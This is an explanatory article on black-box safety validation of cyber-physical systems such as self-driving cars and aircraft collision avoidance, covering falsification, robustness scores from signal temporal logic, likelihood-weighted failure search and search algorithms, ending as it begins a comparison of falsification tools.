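# Safety validation of black-box systems: searching for failures and computing the most likely one

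## What safety validation asks of a system that cannot be inspected

Safety validation means checking that a system behaves safely in the conditions it will meet in use. Engineers validate aircraft, cars and ships mostly in simulation, since provoking a crash on a real road puts people in danger. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) collects the methods that need no knowledge of the system's internals. In a cyber-physical system, such as a robot or an airliner, software and physical machinery interact over time. Corso and colleagues consider such a system safe if testers have either explored the possible conditions adequately and found no failure, or estimated the probability of failure and found it below an acceptable threshold.

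### The parts of the problem

A car with automatic emergency braking drives towards a pedestrian crossing. The braking software is the *system under test*. The rest of the scene, including the road, the weather and the pedestrian, is the *environment*. Some things in the environment vary from run to run, and in a simulator the tester can set them: how far ahead of the car the pedestrian steps out, how fast they walk, how wet the road is, and how large an error the distance sensor makes. Each of these is a *disturbance*. A complete setting of the disturbances is a *test point*, written x, and the *design space* is the set of all test points the tester may try.

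Sometimes x is a short list of numbers, but often it is a sequence with new disturbances at every moment of the run, which makes the design space enormous. If the pedestrian can do any of five things each second, a twenty-second scene has about 95 trillion versions.

Some points x in the design space come up more often in real use than others. The *operational model*, p(x), is the probability distribution that describes how often each one does. Engineers build it from expert judgement or data. For example, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) fitted models of human drivers to recordings of American highway traffic.

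The last part is the *safety requirement*, written ψ, which specifies a bad event that must not happen. A common requirement in aviation is that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Running the simulator on x produces a record of everything that happened, f(x). If the record satisfies the requirement, f(x) ∈ ψ. Otherwise f(x) ∉ ψ, and x belongs to the *failure region*. A single recorded run can show that the system violates a requirement of this kind. It can't show this for a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as "the car arrives", because a car that hasn't arrived by the end of the run may still arrive later.

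A requirement such as "do not hit pedestrians" concerns both the car and the pedestrian. Testers cannot check it by examining the braking software alone, so they have to run the system together with its environment.

### Black, white and grey boxes

Corso and colleagues define a system as a *black box* when its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Testers choose its inputs and watch its outputs. A *white box* can be described analytically or in a formal modelling language, and a *grey box* lies in between. For example, testers might separate a car's image classifier from the rest of the software and analyse the two differently.

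Whether a system is a black box depends not only on whether testers have information about it, but also on what they can do with that information. A large neural network can be a black box even to people who have all its weights, if the weights do not help them predict a failure. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, add deliberate concealment to the definition, because a simulated ship may combine modules from several suppliers who deliver only compiled code to protect their intellectual property.

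There are also reasons to test a system as a black box even when its internals are available. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, point out that good results for separate components do not give a risk figure for the whole car, and that inserting test equipment between components can change how the car fails. A manufacturer may also be more willing to cooperate with a regulator or outside tester if it does not have to disclose its design.

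### Validation and formal verification

Engineers distinguish verification, which is proving that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which is making sure that it serves its purpose in the place where people will use it. *Formal verification* is the strict version of the first: a mathematical proof that the system is safe under every disturbance. Sitorus and colleagues express the contrast with testing in formulas that, in the notation used for the braking car, come down to this:

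Testing: f(x) ∈ ψ for every x in a chosen, finite set of test points.

Verification: f(x) ∈ ψ for every x in the design space.

Only a proof of the second statement rules out failure, but such a proof is hard to produce. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the main techniques. A model checker goes through all the states and paths of a mathematical model, and a theorem prover looks for a logical derivation of the requirement. If the prover finds none, the requirement may or may not hold. Both techniques are difficult to apply to large and complicated systems, so users often simplify the model or treat only part of the system, and the proof then covers only the simplified model or that part.

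Verification is harder for neural networks. For most modern networks the problem is NP-hard, as Norden and colleagues note, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. The 2021 survey put networks with millions of parameters generally out of reach, but practice has since advanced. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list benchmarks that include 13,000-parameter networks for aircraft collision avoidance and an image classifier with 138 million parameters. They still call neural network verification an open problem. The properties in such contests also tend to be narrow. A typical task is to prove, within a time limit, that no small change to one given image alters the network's answer, which does not prove that a car using the network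 will stop in time.

One entrant in the 2026 competition, SobolBox, treated the networks as black boxes. It sampled inputs, refined the most promising ones by optimisation, and reported that a property held when the range of outputs it had found excluded a violation. Its developer described these reports as "high-confidence but unsound". No amount of sampling can prove that a property holds, because a failure may lie between the samples, but anyone can reproduce a failure that sampling does find.

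### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide black-box safety validation into three tasks.

*Falsification* is the search for any failing input at all:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

*Most-likely failure analysis* is the search for the failing input with the highest value under the operational model:

maximise p(x) over all x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

*Failure probability estimation* is the computation of how often the system fails when conditions arise as they do in real use:

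P(fail) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], with x drawn from p.

The indicator 1{…} equals one when the run fails and zero otherwise, so its expected value E is the long-run share of runs that fail.

Back at the crossing, suppose that the tester has divided the design space into separate conditions and that the car hits the pedestrian in 32 of them. In one, the pedestrian sprints out three metres ahead of the bumper, which happens once in ten million approaches. In another, the pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van onto a wet road, four times in a million. The other thirty are different mixtures of dusk, dark clothing and small sensor errors, and each comes up once in a million approaches. (The numbers are invented.)

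A falsification algorithm succeeds once it returns any of the 32 failures, including the sprinter. That is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether the software has a fault and needs a case that reproduces it. An engineer who has to decide what to look at first, or who wants to know what an ordinary accident with this car would look like, needs the most likely failure, which is the parked van. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all 32, which is 34.1 in a million, or roughly one collision in 29,000 approaches. Most of that total comes from the thirty dusk conditions, although none of them is the most likely failure. Someone deciding whether the car may go on sale needs the failure probability. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) call estimating failure probability an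 important step in certifying safety-critical systems.

When disturbances are continuous, such as speed or distance, p(x) is a probability density. The sum becomes an integral, and the value of p(x) at a single point is no longer a probability.

### What random testing costs

All three tasks can be done by drawing test points from p(x), running them and counting the failures, but this takes too long when failures are rare. If the system fails with probability P on each run, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N independent runs is 1 − (1 − P)^N. When P is one in a million, there is still a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures in a million runs. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one requires about three million runs, which would take one computer most of a year at ten seconds a run.

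Measuring the probability costs far more than glimpsing a single failure. Norden and colleagues give the number of runs needed for a relative error of about ε as

N ≳ (1 − P) / (P ε²).

For a one-in-a-million failure and an error of ten per cent, N is about a hundred million. At ten seconds each, that many runs would take more than thirty years of computing.

The same arithmetic applies on real roads, where test runs are slower. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) applied it to New York's taxis, using figures of 941 million miles a year and seven crashes in 2015 that killed or seriously injured someone, or one every 134 million miles. They estimated that testers would need to drive at least three times that distance, about 400 million miles, without such a crash to show that a self-driving car is at least as safe. They called even these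 test lengths optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the test miles are representative and that faults occur independently. Manufacturers also update their software regularly, sometimes daily, and miles driven with the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

Random testing also wastes the information in near misses. A run in which the car stops twenty centimetres short of the pedestrian counts as a pass, just like a run on an empty road, and has no effect on the choice of the next test point. A search algorithm can use the near miss if each run has a number measuring how narrowly it passed or failed (its *robustness*).

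### Failures that no driver could avoid

Safety validation needs more than an algorithm that can find a failure. Failures are rare under random testing, but an algorithm that can choose disturbances freely can nearly always find one. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No driver, human or automatic, could avoid that collision. A tester who controls the other car can therefore "falsify" every driving system, good or bad, and learns nothing about the difference between them.

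O'Kelly and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to require a driving system to be safe in all scenarios. They also doubt that anyone can write a consistent rule limiting the requirement to crashes for which the car is to blame. For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether that was correct depends on who else was near the junction and on how the rule treats traffic violations, and each exception to the rule leads to another. They propose estimating the probability of an accident under normal traffic instead.

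Failures can be sorted by how likely they are, but not by who is to blame. The swerving car stays in the design space, but its p(x) is tiny, so it ranks far below a failure that involves a wet road and a parked van. Norden and colleagues complain that without such a ranking, falsification algorithms often return exotic scenarios that don't help in deciding what to fix next.

This is a fair criticism of falsification on the open road, but less so elsewhere. A programming error that makes the brakes release is worth finding however odd the conditions that exposed it, and falsification works even when nobody has a credible p(x). Any mistake in the operational model carries over to the likelihood-based tasks. If the model has pedestrians stepping out from behind vans only a fifth as often as they really do, the van scenario is put at 0.8 in a million and ranks below the dusk conditions, and the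 estimated failure probability is too low. O'Kelly and colleagues concede that their accident probability is meaningful only to the extent that one can estimate how people really drive.

### Where the methods came from

Several engineering fields developed parts of this separately. Control engineers developed falsification, which searches for inputs that make a simulated controller break a formally stated requirement. Tools such as Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011), both add-ons for the MATLAB programming environment, look for the worst violation rather than the most likely one. Structural engineers need to know which combination of loads and weak materials is most likely to bring a structure down, and they call that combination the *design point*.

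Work on aircraft collision avoidance combined the search for failures with an assessment of their likelihood. Lee and colleagues obtained prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to advise pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. They searched simulated encounters for the most likely ways in which two or three aircraft could come too close. Their method, adaptive stress testing, builds up the failure one step at a time. They reported the results to the developers, who were still working on the design.

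The 2021 survey described these lines of work in a common notation and sorted the algorithms by the tasks they suit. Three of its five authors, Mykel Kochenderfer, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, then wrote a textbook with Sydney Katz, *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, November 2026). According to Penguin Random House, the book covers falsification and failure probability estimation, then formal methods such as reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can reach.

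## Scoring how close a run came to failure

A search algorithm chooses its next test point from the results of earlier ones. When almost every run passes, pass/fail results don't give it enough information to choose well. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) illustrate this in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* with a car whose speed must stay below 120 for thirty seconds. A drive that peaks at 70 and a drive that peaks at 115 both pass, but the second is much closer to a violation, so a small change to it is a more promising next test.

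Testers give each run a *cost* c(x), which falls as the run gets closer to failure and drops below a threshold (usually zero) when the run fails. Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem. The algorithm tries inputs, moves towards those with lower cost, and stops when the cost goes below the threshold. It needs only the outputs of each run, so it works on a black box.

### Miss distance

The simplest cost is the *miss distance*, the smallest distance between two vehicles, or between a car and a pedestrian, during the run. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, use a similar cost in a test at a pedestrian crossing. If a run ends without a collision, they penalise it by the distance between the pedestrian and the car at the end. The search then moves the pedestrian towards the car early on and finds collisions sooner. Measuring at the end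 is cruder than measuring at the closest point, because a pedestrian whom the car narrowly misses and who keeps walking counts as a wide miss.

Miss distance works well when the requirement concerns a single distance. The requirement for aircraft concerns two, because they must be at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically. An aircraft that passes 150 feet directly above another satisfies this requirement. Two aircraft 490 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically violate it, even though they are about 493 feet apart in a straight line. A search that minimised straight-line distance would therefore rank the safe encounter as closer to failure than the actual failure.

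### Writing the requirement as a formula

Testers can avoid this mismatch by deriving the cost from the requirement itself. To do that they first write it in a formal language, most often *signal temporal logic*, which describes quantities that change over time, such as speed or altitude. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a limit, as in "speed < 120". "Not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) combine these statements, and three operators bring in time:

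- *Always* A (□A): A holds at every moment.
- *Eventually* A (◇A): A holds at some moment.
- A *until* B (A U B): A holds at least until B becomes true.

Each operator can have a time interval. Corso and colleagues give the example ◇[0,100](d_goal < 10), which requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds. The deadline makes this requirement testable, because a car that has not come that close after 100 seconds has failed.

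With d_h for the horizontal separation and d_v for the vertical separation, both in feet, the requirement for aircraft is

□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100).

### From the formula to a number

The *robustness* of a run is a number computed from such a formula. It is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin. The standard rules build it up from the basic statements:

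| Statement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| y > limit | y − limit |
| y < limit | limit − y |
| not A | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| always A | the smallest value of A over time |
| eventually A | the largest value of A over time |
| A until B | for each moment, take the smaller of B's value then and A's lowest value before then; keep the largest result |

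The score of an "and" condition is the smaller of its two parts' scores, because both parts have to hold. The score of an "or" condition is the larger, because one part is enough.

For the aircraft, the two basic statements have robustness 500 − d_h and 100 − d_v. "And" takes the smaller of these, and "not" reverses the sign, which turns the smaller into the larger:

−min(500 − d_h, 100 − d_v) = max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100).

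"Always" then takes the minimum over time, so the robustness of the whole run is

ρ = min over t of max(d_h(t) − 500, d_v(t) − 100).

At 450 feet horizontally and 160 feet vertically, the value is max(−50, 60) = +60. The aircraft are too close horizontally, but the 60 feet to spare vertically keeps them safe. At 300 and 80 feet, the value is max(−200, −20) = −20, a near mid-air collision that another 20 feet of vertical separation would have prevented. If both moments occur in one encounter and the value never falls below −20, the run scores −20.

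The formula must take the maximum at each moment before it takes the minimum over time. If one aircraft passes 1,000 feet directly above another and descends to the same altitude a minute later, when they are miles apart, the smallest horizontal and vertical separations in the run are both zero. But they occur at different times, and the aircraft are never in danger. Because the formula takes the maximum first, it scores this run as safe.

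Engineers call a score *sound* if a positive value guarantees that the run satisfies the requirement and a negative value guarantees that it does not. The standard rules are sound, although a value of exactly zero could mean either. They measure margins in distance or speed but not time, so a vehicle that reaches its goal after five seconds can have the same robustness score as one that takes 99. Zhang and colleagues mention other definitions that also account for how long before the deadline the event occurs.

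### Sharp corners

Taking minima and maxima makes robustness awkward to optimise. The score depends on one moment of the run and one quantity at that moment, and when a different moment or quantity takes over, the slope changes abruptly. Methods that follow a gradient do badly at such corners. One remedy is to replace the maximum with a smooth function such as

max_β(a, b) = (1/β) ln(e^(βa) + e^(βb)),

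which comes closer to the true maximum as β grows. A matching formula replaces the minimum.

The smooth function is always larger than the true maximum, which can hide failures. If two aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, both margins are −50, so the robustness is −50. With β = 0.01, the smooth version gives about +19, so a near mid-air collision is scored as safe. With β = 0.1, it gives −43, which has the right sign, but the larger β also makes the corner sharper again.

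Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, noted that earlier smooth versions gave up such guarantees to make optimisation faster. In *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues tested a score built from smooth functions and sums over time on five problems, each with a known failure. The search found none of these failures in 500 runs (1,000 for the hardest problem). The scores changed from run to run but stayed positive, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the score's lack of soundness was to blame.

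In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues give a smooth score for training neural networks, with formal proofs that the score is sound and its derivative is correct. Smoothness helps less in black-box testing, because a tester who cannot see inside the system cannot compute how the run changes with x, even if the score is smooth. The search method in Chen and colleagues' experiment used no gradients, and ordinary robustness did as well there as any other score, or nearly as well.

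### Mismatched units

A more serious problem for black-box search is that one quantity can drown out another. Many industrial requirements have the form "if this happens, the system must respond like that". Zhang and colleagues take a car whose speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The robustness at each moment is

max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20).

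At 2,500 revolutions per minute and a speed of 45, the two margins are 1,500 and 25, and the score is 1,500. The car can slow to a standstill without changing the score, so the search gets no information about speed. If the engineer measures revolutions per hour instead, the first margin grows to 90,000 and the imbalance gets worse.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of units on the falsification tool Breach. One test required a car's speed and engine revolutions to both stay below set limits. They multiplied the speed and its limit by the same factor, which leaves the requirement physically the same, and ran the search 30 times for each factor. In one version of the test, Breach found a violation in 15 of the 30 searches with the original units, in all 30 with speed divided by 100, and in none with speed multiplied by ten.

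This happens because "and" takes the minimum of the two margins. In this model the car can exceed the speed limit but not the limit on revolutions. The search tries to exceed the speed limit only when the speed margin is the smaller number. Otherwise it spends its whole budget trying to exceed the limit on revolutions.

One remedy is *normalisation*, which puts all the quantities on a similar scale. Corso and colleagues point out that this requires knowing each quantity's range, which testers may not know in advance. It can also make the search less successful. In the test above, multiplying speed by ten put it on roughly the same scale as revolutions but cut Breach's average across five versions of the requirement from 11.2 successes in 30 to 0.4. A common scale makes the margins comparable, but testers still can't tell from it which limit the system can actually break.

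Zhang and colleagues keep the margins separate and treat the choice between them as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays best by playing them. Before each step, the algorithm picks one part of the requirement and tries to lower that part's score alone. The reward is the fraction of the part's highest score that the search has removed so far, so the units cancel. The algorithm mostly picks the part with the higher reward and occasionally tries the other. With speed multiplied by ten, it averaged 27.6 successes in 30.

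An "or" requirement is violated only when both parts are violated at once, so the algorithm scores the chosen part only at moments when the other is already violated. For the aircraft, it would score vertical separation only while the two were within 500 feet horizontally. This assumes that each part is easy to violate on its own, and the 2019 version handles only two parts.

### Adding likelihood

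Robustness measures severity, so minimising it leads to the worst violation rather than the most likely one. In near mid-air collisions, the lowest possible score is −100, when the aircraft are at exactly the same altitude. Minimisation favours this encounter even if it almost never occurs and aircraft often pass 95 feet apart vertically.

Corso and colleagues describe two ways to bring the operational model p(x) into the cost. The first switches from one quantity to the other when the run fails:

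c′(x) = c(x) if the run passes, and −p(x) if it fails.

Passing runs have a cost of zero or more. Failing runs have a negative cost, which is lower for more likely failures, so the minimum of the function is the most likely failure. But the cost jumps at the edge of the failure region, and the probability p(x) can be tiny. A sequence of twenty disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and an optimiser may not detect the difference between two numbers that small. Adaptive stress testing avoids such small numbers by summing the logarithms of the probabilities at each step.

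The second way subtracts a multiple of the likelihood everywhere:

c′(x) = c(x) − λp(x), with λ > 0.

Stanford AI Lab, in a blog post on these methods, calls the switching cost the ideal but notes that this one may be easier to optimise in practice. It has no jump, and it draws the search towards likely conditions even before it has found a failure. The difficulty is choosing λ. Take three invented encounters, with p in chances per million:

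| Encounter | Robustness | p | λ = 10 | λ = 30 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe pass | +60 | 6 | 0 | −120 | **−540** |
| Ordinary failure | −20 | 4 | −60 | **−140** | −420 |
| Severe, rare failure | −95 | 0.1 | **−96** | −98 | −105 |

The last three columns give the cost, with the lowest in bold. If λ is 10, likelihood barely affects the cost, and the search returns the severe failure, which is forty times rarer than the ordinary one. If λ is 100, likelihood outweighs safety, and the search returns an encounter that is not a failure. The search returns the ordinary failure only if λ is between about 19 and 40.

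There may be no suitable λ. If the safe encounter has a probability of 500 per million instead of 6, λ would have to be both below 0.16 for the ordinary failure to beat the safe pass and above 19 for it to beat the severe failure. This case is more realistic, because safe runs are usually far more common than failures. The right λ also depends on the units of robustness, so it changes if feet are replaced with metres. The subtraction is therefore better for guiding the search than for defining its goal. A tester can keep every failing run the search finds and rank them by p(x) afterwards, so that the final comparison doesn't depend on λ.

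The cost can include other preferences in the same way. Corso and colleagues mention driving tests that penalise other vehicles for breaking traffic laws, which steers the search away from collisions caused by reckless drivers.

### When the result is only yes or no

Some systems give no measure of how close a run came to failure. For example, a program that looks for a runway in a camera image may report only whether it found one, so the score can take only two values.

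Chen and colleagues tested what this loses by giving every basic comparison a value of +100 or −100, whatever its margin. On their five problems, searches using ordinary robustness found a failure after 26 to 352 runs. The two-valued score took longer on every problem, for example 127 runs instead of 26 to steer a projectile into a forbidden area. The two-valued score did better on four of nine requirements for an automatic transmission. Most of these failures took fewer than 100 runs on average to find with either score, so guidance could not save many. On the hardest requirement, ordinary robustness found a failure in eight of ten searches, while the two-valued score found none.

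When a test reports only pass or fail, the search has no score to guide it towards a first failure. Once it has found one, it can use the likelihood p(x), which is still graded, to move towards more likely failures, checking each time that the system still fails. Bayesian safety validation, the method of Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, deals with pass/fail results by fitting a statistical model to those seen so far.

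## How search algorithms find failures

Most search algorithms need a score for each run, and some need more from the simulator. A supplier's compiled ship module may accept a complete test point and return only a score. Other simulators let the tester pause a run, read the position and speed of everything in it, and continue from there in several ways. These capabilities often determine which algorithm a tester can use, before anyone compares performance.

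| What the tester must be able to do | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Run a complete test point and read its score | Simulated annealing, evolutionary algorithms, Bayesian optimisation |
| Score an unfinished run and then extend it | Las Vegas tree search |
| Read the state, and replay a run exactly or restart from a saved state | Rapidly-exploring random trees |
| Start the simulator in any chosen state | Multiple shooting, trees grown backwards from a failure |

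### Searching with only a score

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through a standard test problem in which a simulated car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. A test point consists of seven throttle settings from 0 to 100 and three brake settings from 0 to 325. The throttle settings are spaced evenly over 50 seconds, as are the brake settings, and the simulator interpolates between them. The robustness is 120 minus the top speed in the first 20 seconds.

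Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 and a robustness of +0.42, a near miss. Full throttle throughout gives a top speed of 120.2 and a robustness of −0.21, a failure. The fourth throttle setting causes the difference, even though it applies at 25 seconds, after the deadline, because in the near miss the throttle starts falling towards it at about 17 seconds.

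*Simulated annealing* is a random walk that mostly moves towards lower cost. One iteration from a current test point x goes as follows:

1. Change x at random to get a candidate x′, and run it.
2. If x′ fails, return it and stop.
3. If x′ has a lower cost than x, move to x′.
4. Otherwise move to x′ with probability exp(−β × increase in cost), and stay at x if the move is refused.

Suppose the search is at the near miss and the candidate has slightly less throttle early on, which raises the robustness from 0.42 to 1.42. The search accepts this worse point 61 per cent of the time with β = 0.5, and less than one per cent of the time with β = 5. A small β lets the search escape a *local minimum*, a test point that passes but has lower robustness than all its neighbours. Raising β during the search makes the search settle. Changing units also alters the acceptance rate, because β multiplies a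 difference in robustness. For example, multiplying all speeds by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

Search algorithms usually make a candidate by adding a small random amount to each number, which works badly near the limits of the design space. In the near miss, all ten numbers are at a limit. A small random change to all of them stays within the limits only if every number moves the right way, which happens once in 1,024 attempts. Corso and colleagues describe a remedy called hit-and-run, which picks a random direction, calculates how far the search can go that way without breaking a limit, and picks a random distance within that range. At the near miss, the range is zero for almost every direction, so a later version sets the distance for each number separately.

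*Evolutionary algorithms* keep a population of test points. Points with low objective values are more likely to become parents. Crossover might join the first half of one throttle sequence to the second half of another, and mutation then changes a few values at random. These algorithms are not guaranteed to reach the minimum, but they have worked on very large input spaces, including tests of software that keeps several aircraft apart.

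A widely used variant, the *covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy* (CMA-ES), replaces the parents with a bell-shaped probability distribution over the design space. In each round it draws a batch of test points, moves the centre of the bell towards those with the lowest cost, and stretches the bell in the directions that lowered the cost. For the car, it could stretch the bell in the direction where the early throttle settings rise together. Describing the bell's shape takes 55 numbers when a test point has ten numbers, and about half a million when it has a thousand, so long sequences are a problem.

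*Bayesian optimisation* is meant for simulations that take minutes or hours. It fits a surrogate model to the runs so far, uses the model to choose a test point that looks likely to lower the cost, runs that test and refits the model. It also works when the simulator gives a different cost each time for the same test point. The usual surrogate, a Gaussian process, becomes slow with many runs and unreliable with many inputs. One remedy is to use a coarse model of the whole space to pick a region and a separate, finer model to search inside it.

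All these algorithms treat a whole sequence of disturbances as one point. For the pedestrian with five possible moves a second, each extra second multiplies the number of sequences by five. If a run puts the car in a dangerous position at second eight and the car recovers, the algorithm can't go back to second eight and try another move. It has to simulate a new run from the beginning.

### Growing a tree of partial runs

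Tree methods reuse the beginnings of runs. The *rapidly-exploring random tree* comes from robotics, where engineers use it to plan a robot's path around obstacles. In safety validation the path leads to a failure, and the disturbances do the steering. The input is a starting state and a definition of failure, and the output is a sequence of disturbances that leads from one to the other. The algorithm repeats five steps:

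1. Draw a random state as a temporary goal.
2. Find the state already in the tree that is closest to the goal.
3. Look for a disturbance that moves the system from that state towards the goal. With a black box, this means trying several and keeping the best.
4. Simulate one time step with that disturbance.
5. Add the new state to the tree, and stop if it is a failure.

In the pedestrian crossing example, suppose the state is the car's distance from the crossing and the pedestrian's distance from the car's path, both in metres. A real state would also include their speeds. The tree contains (30, 4) and (20, 3), and the algorithm draws the goal (12, 1). It picks (20, 3), which is 8.2 metres from the goal, over (30, 4), which is 18.2 metres away. From (20, 3) it simulates one second with the pedestrian standing, walking and running, and gets (8, 3), (9, 1.5) and (11, 0). Running ends closest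 to the goal, so the algorithm adds (11, 0) to the tree. In this state the pedestrian is in the car's path, 11 metres ahead of the braking car. A later iteration can continue directly from this state if the simulator can restart from a saved state. Otherwise, the algorithm replays the branch from the beginning.

The basic version needs no cost function, because random goals pull the tree into parts of the state space it has not yet reached. This works poorly when the system can reach only a small part of that space, because most goals are then states that no disturbance can produce. The same few states at the edge of the tree are repeatedly the closest to these goals, and the tree stops growing. Corso and colleagues list several repairs, such as adding a penalty to a state's distance each time it fails to produce anything new, or drawing more goals where the cost is low. Straight-line distance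 can also be a poor measure of how easily the system can get from one state to another. For example, a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour is close to being stopped one metre ahead by this measure, but it can't brake that quickly. Estimating the travel time between states is better but requires extra simulations or knowledge of the system.

Randomness inside the simulator is a more basic obstacle to tree search. If replaying the same disturbances can lead to a different state each time, the stored tree no longer describes their effects accurately. Long runs can also require impractically large trees.

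Some algorithms grow the search tree backwards from a collision, looking for earlier states that lead to it, which is useful when collisions are rare. After each extension, the algorithm simulates the whole branch again and drops it if it no longer ends in a collision. This takes more computation, but the backward search found rare failures of an adaptive cruise control better than the forward version did. The method requires a simulator that can start in any state the algorithm chooses.

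*Multiple shooting* needs the same access. It simulates many short, unconnected segments and then tries to link them. The algorithm divides the state space into cells, starts segments from random states inside them, and records the cell where each segment ends. It then looks for a chain of cells from the start to a failure. The chain usually has gaps, because two states in the same cell can differ. For example, one segment may end with the pedestrian 1.9 metres from the car's path, while the next begins at 0.1 metres. The algorithm therefore simulates all the chain's disturbances as one continuous run. If that run ends in failure, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise, it makes the cells smaller and searches again along the promising chains only. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, although the algorithm stores only the cells it visits. If it finds no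 chain, it returns nothing, but there may still be a path to failure that the random segments missed.

*Las Vegas tree search* builds a run from pieces and requires less of the simulator. It assumes that extreme disturbances are the most likely to cause failures and that the input should change no more often than necessary. It therefore starts with long pieces at extreme values, such as full throttle for many seconds, and moves to shorter and milder ones if these don't cause a failure. After each piece, it calculates the lowest and highest robustness that the finished run could have. The run has already failed if the highest value is negative. If the lowest is positive, no continuation can fail, so the algorithm abandons the run. For the car, this happens after 20 seconds without a violation, so the remaining 30 seconds don't have to be simulated. The algorithm does worse when a failure needs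 moderate inputs, because it tries extreme ones first.

Monte Carlo tree search and reinforcement learning also build a run one disturbance at a time, and adaptive stress testing uses both.

### Rules that describe a failure

A failing sequence can contain hundreds of numbers, and an engineer still has to work out which of them mattered. Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, a doctoral thesis, criticises sampling methods for producing examples of failures without a general description. His answer is the *failure description*, a short rule φ about the disturbances, in signal temporal logic, such that every sequence that satisfies the rule makes the system fail:

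x satisfies φ ⟹ c(x) < ε,

where ε is the failure threshold. At the crossing, a rule might be □[2,4](pedestrian speed > 2): whenever the pedestrian moves faster than two metres a second from second two to second four, the car hits them. An engineer can read this and check what the braking software assumes about walking speed.

*Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) searches for such rules with *genetic programming*, an evolutionary algorithm with a population of formulas. Crossover swaps parts of two formulas, and mutation changes a part at random. To score a formula, the algorithm generates disturbance sequences that satisfy it, runs them and averages their costs. In two driving scenarios, the method found about ten times as many failures as an importance-sampling baseline, and the failures it found were more likely. The rules also helped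 to identify flaws in the driving software.

The average cost only roughly indicates whether every sequence that satisfies a rule fails. If nine runs pass at +1 each and one crashes at −20, the average is −1.1, so the rule appears to describe failures even though most runs pass. A tester should therefore also count how many of the sampled runs that satisfy the rule fail. Even if all of them do, other runs that satisfy the rule remain untested.

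### Breaking a scene into pairs

A scene with many vehicles has too many states for exhaustive methods. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied a car turning left at a T-junction with four other vehicles nearby. Each vehicle could be in one of 15 positions and two lanes, at one of 15 speeds, with its turn signal on or off, which makes 900 states. A computer can handle the 810,000 joint states of two vehicles, but five vehicles have about 590 trillion.

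They therefore split the scene into four problems, each with the tested car and one other vehicle. For each pair they calculated the probability v(s) that a collision follows from state s. It is one at a collision and zero when the run ends safely, and elsewhere

v(s) = Σ p(x | s) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the other vehicle's possible disturbances x, and s′ is the state that follows. This is *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the collisions. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance, with no other randomness.

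To recombine the pairs they trained a neural network on runs of the full scene:

v(s) ≈ w₀(s) v_base(s) + w₁(s) v₁(s) + … + w₄(s) v₄(s).

The functions v₁ to v₄ are the solutions for the pairs, and the weights w set how much each one counts in a given state. The term v_base, an estimate learned from scratch, is included because the pairs leave out chain reactions, in which one car's braking makes a second car swerve into a third.

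The search uses these estimates to favour disturbances that lead towards a collision, multiplying each disturbance's normal probability by v(s′)/v(s). Suppose that another driver suddenly speeds up once in 1,000 steps, and that half of such cases end in a collision. The driver does nothing unusual with a probability of 0.976, and a collision then follows once in 10,000 cases. The search therefore draws the sudden speed-up about five times as often as normal driving. In both experiments, one with two vehicles and one with five, the method found more failures than random sampling and two forms of importance sampling did. However, unlike the simpler optimisers, it has to read the state at every step.

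### How the tools compare

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition compares falsification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight tools, with ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The participants ran their own tools, and the organisers re-checked the reported failures where their software allowed it.

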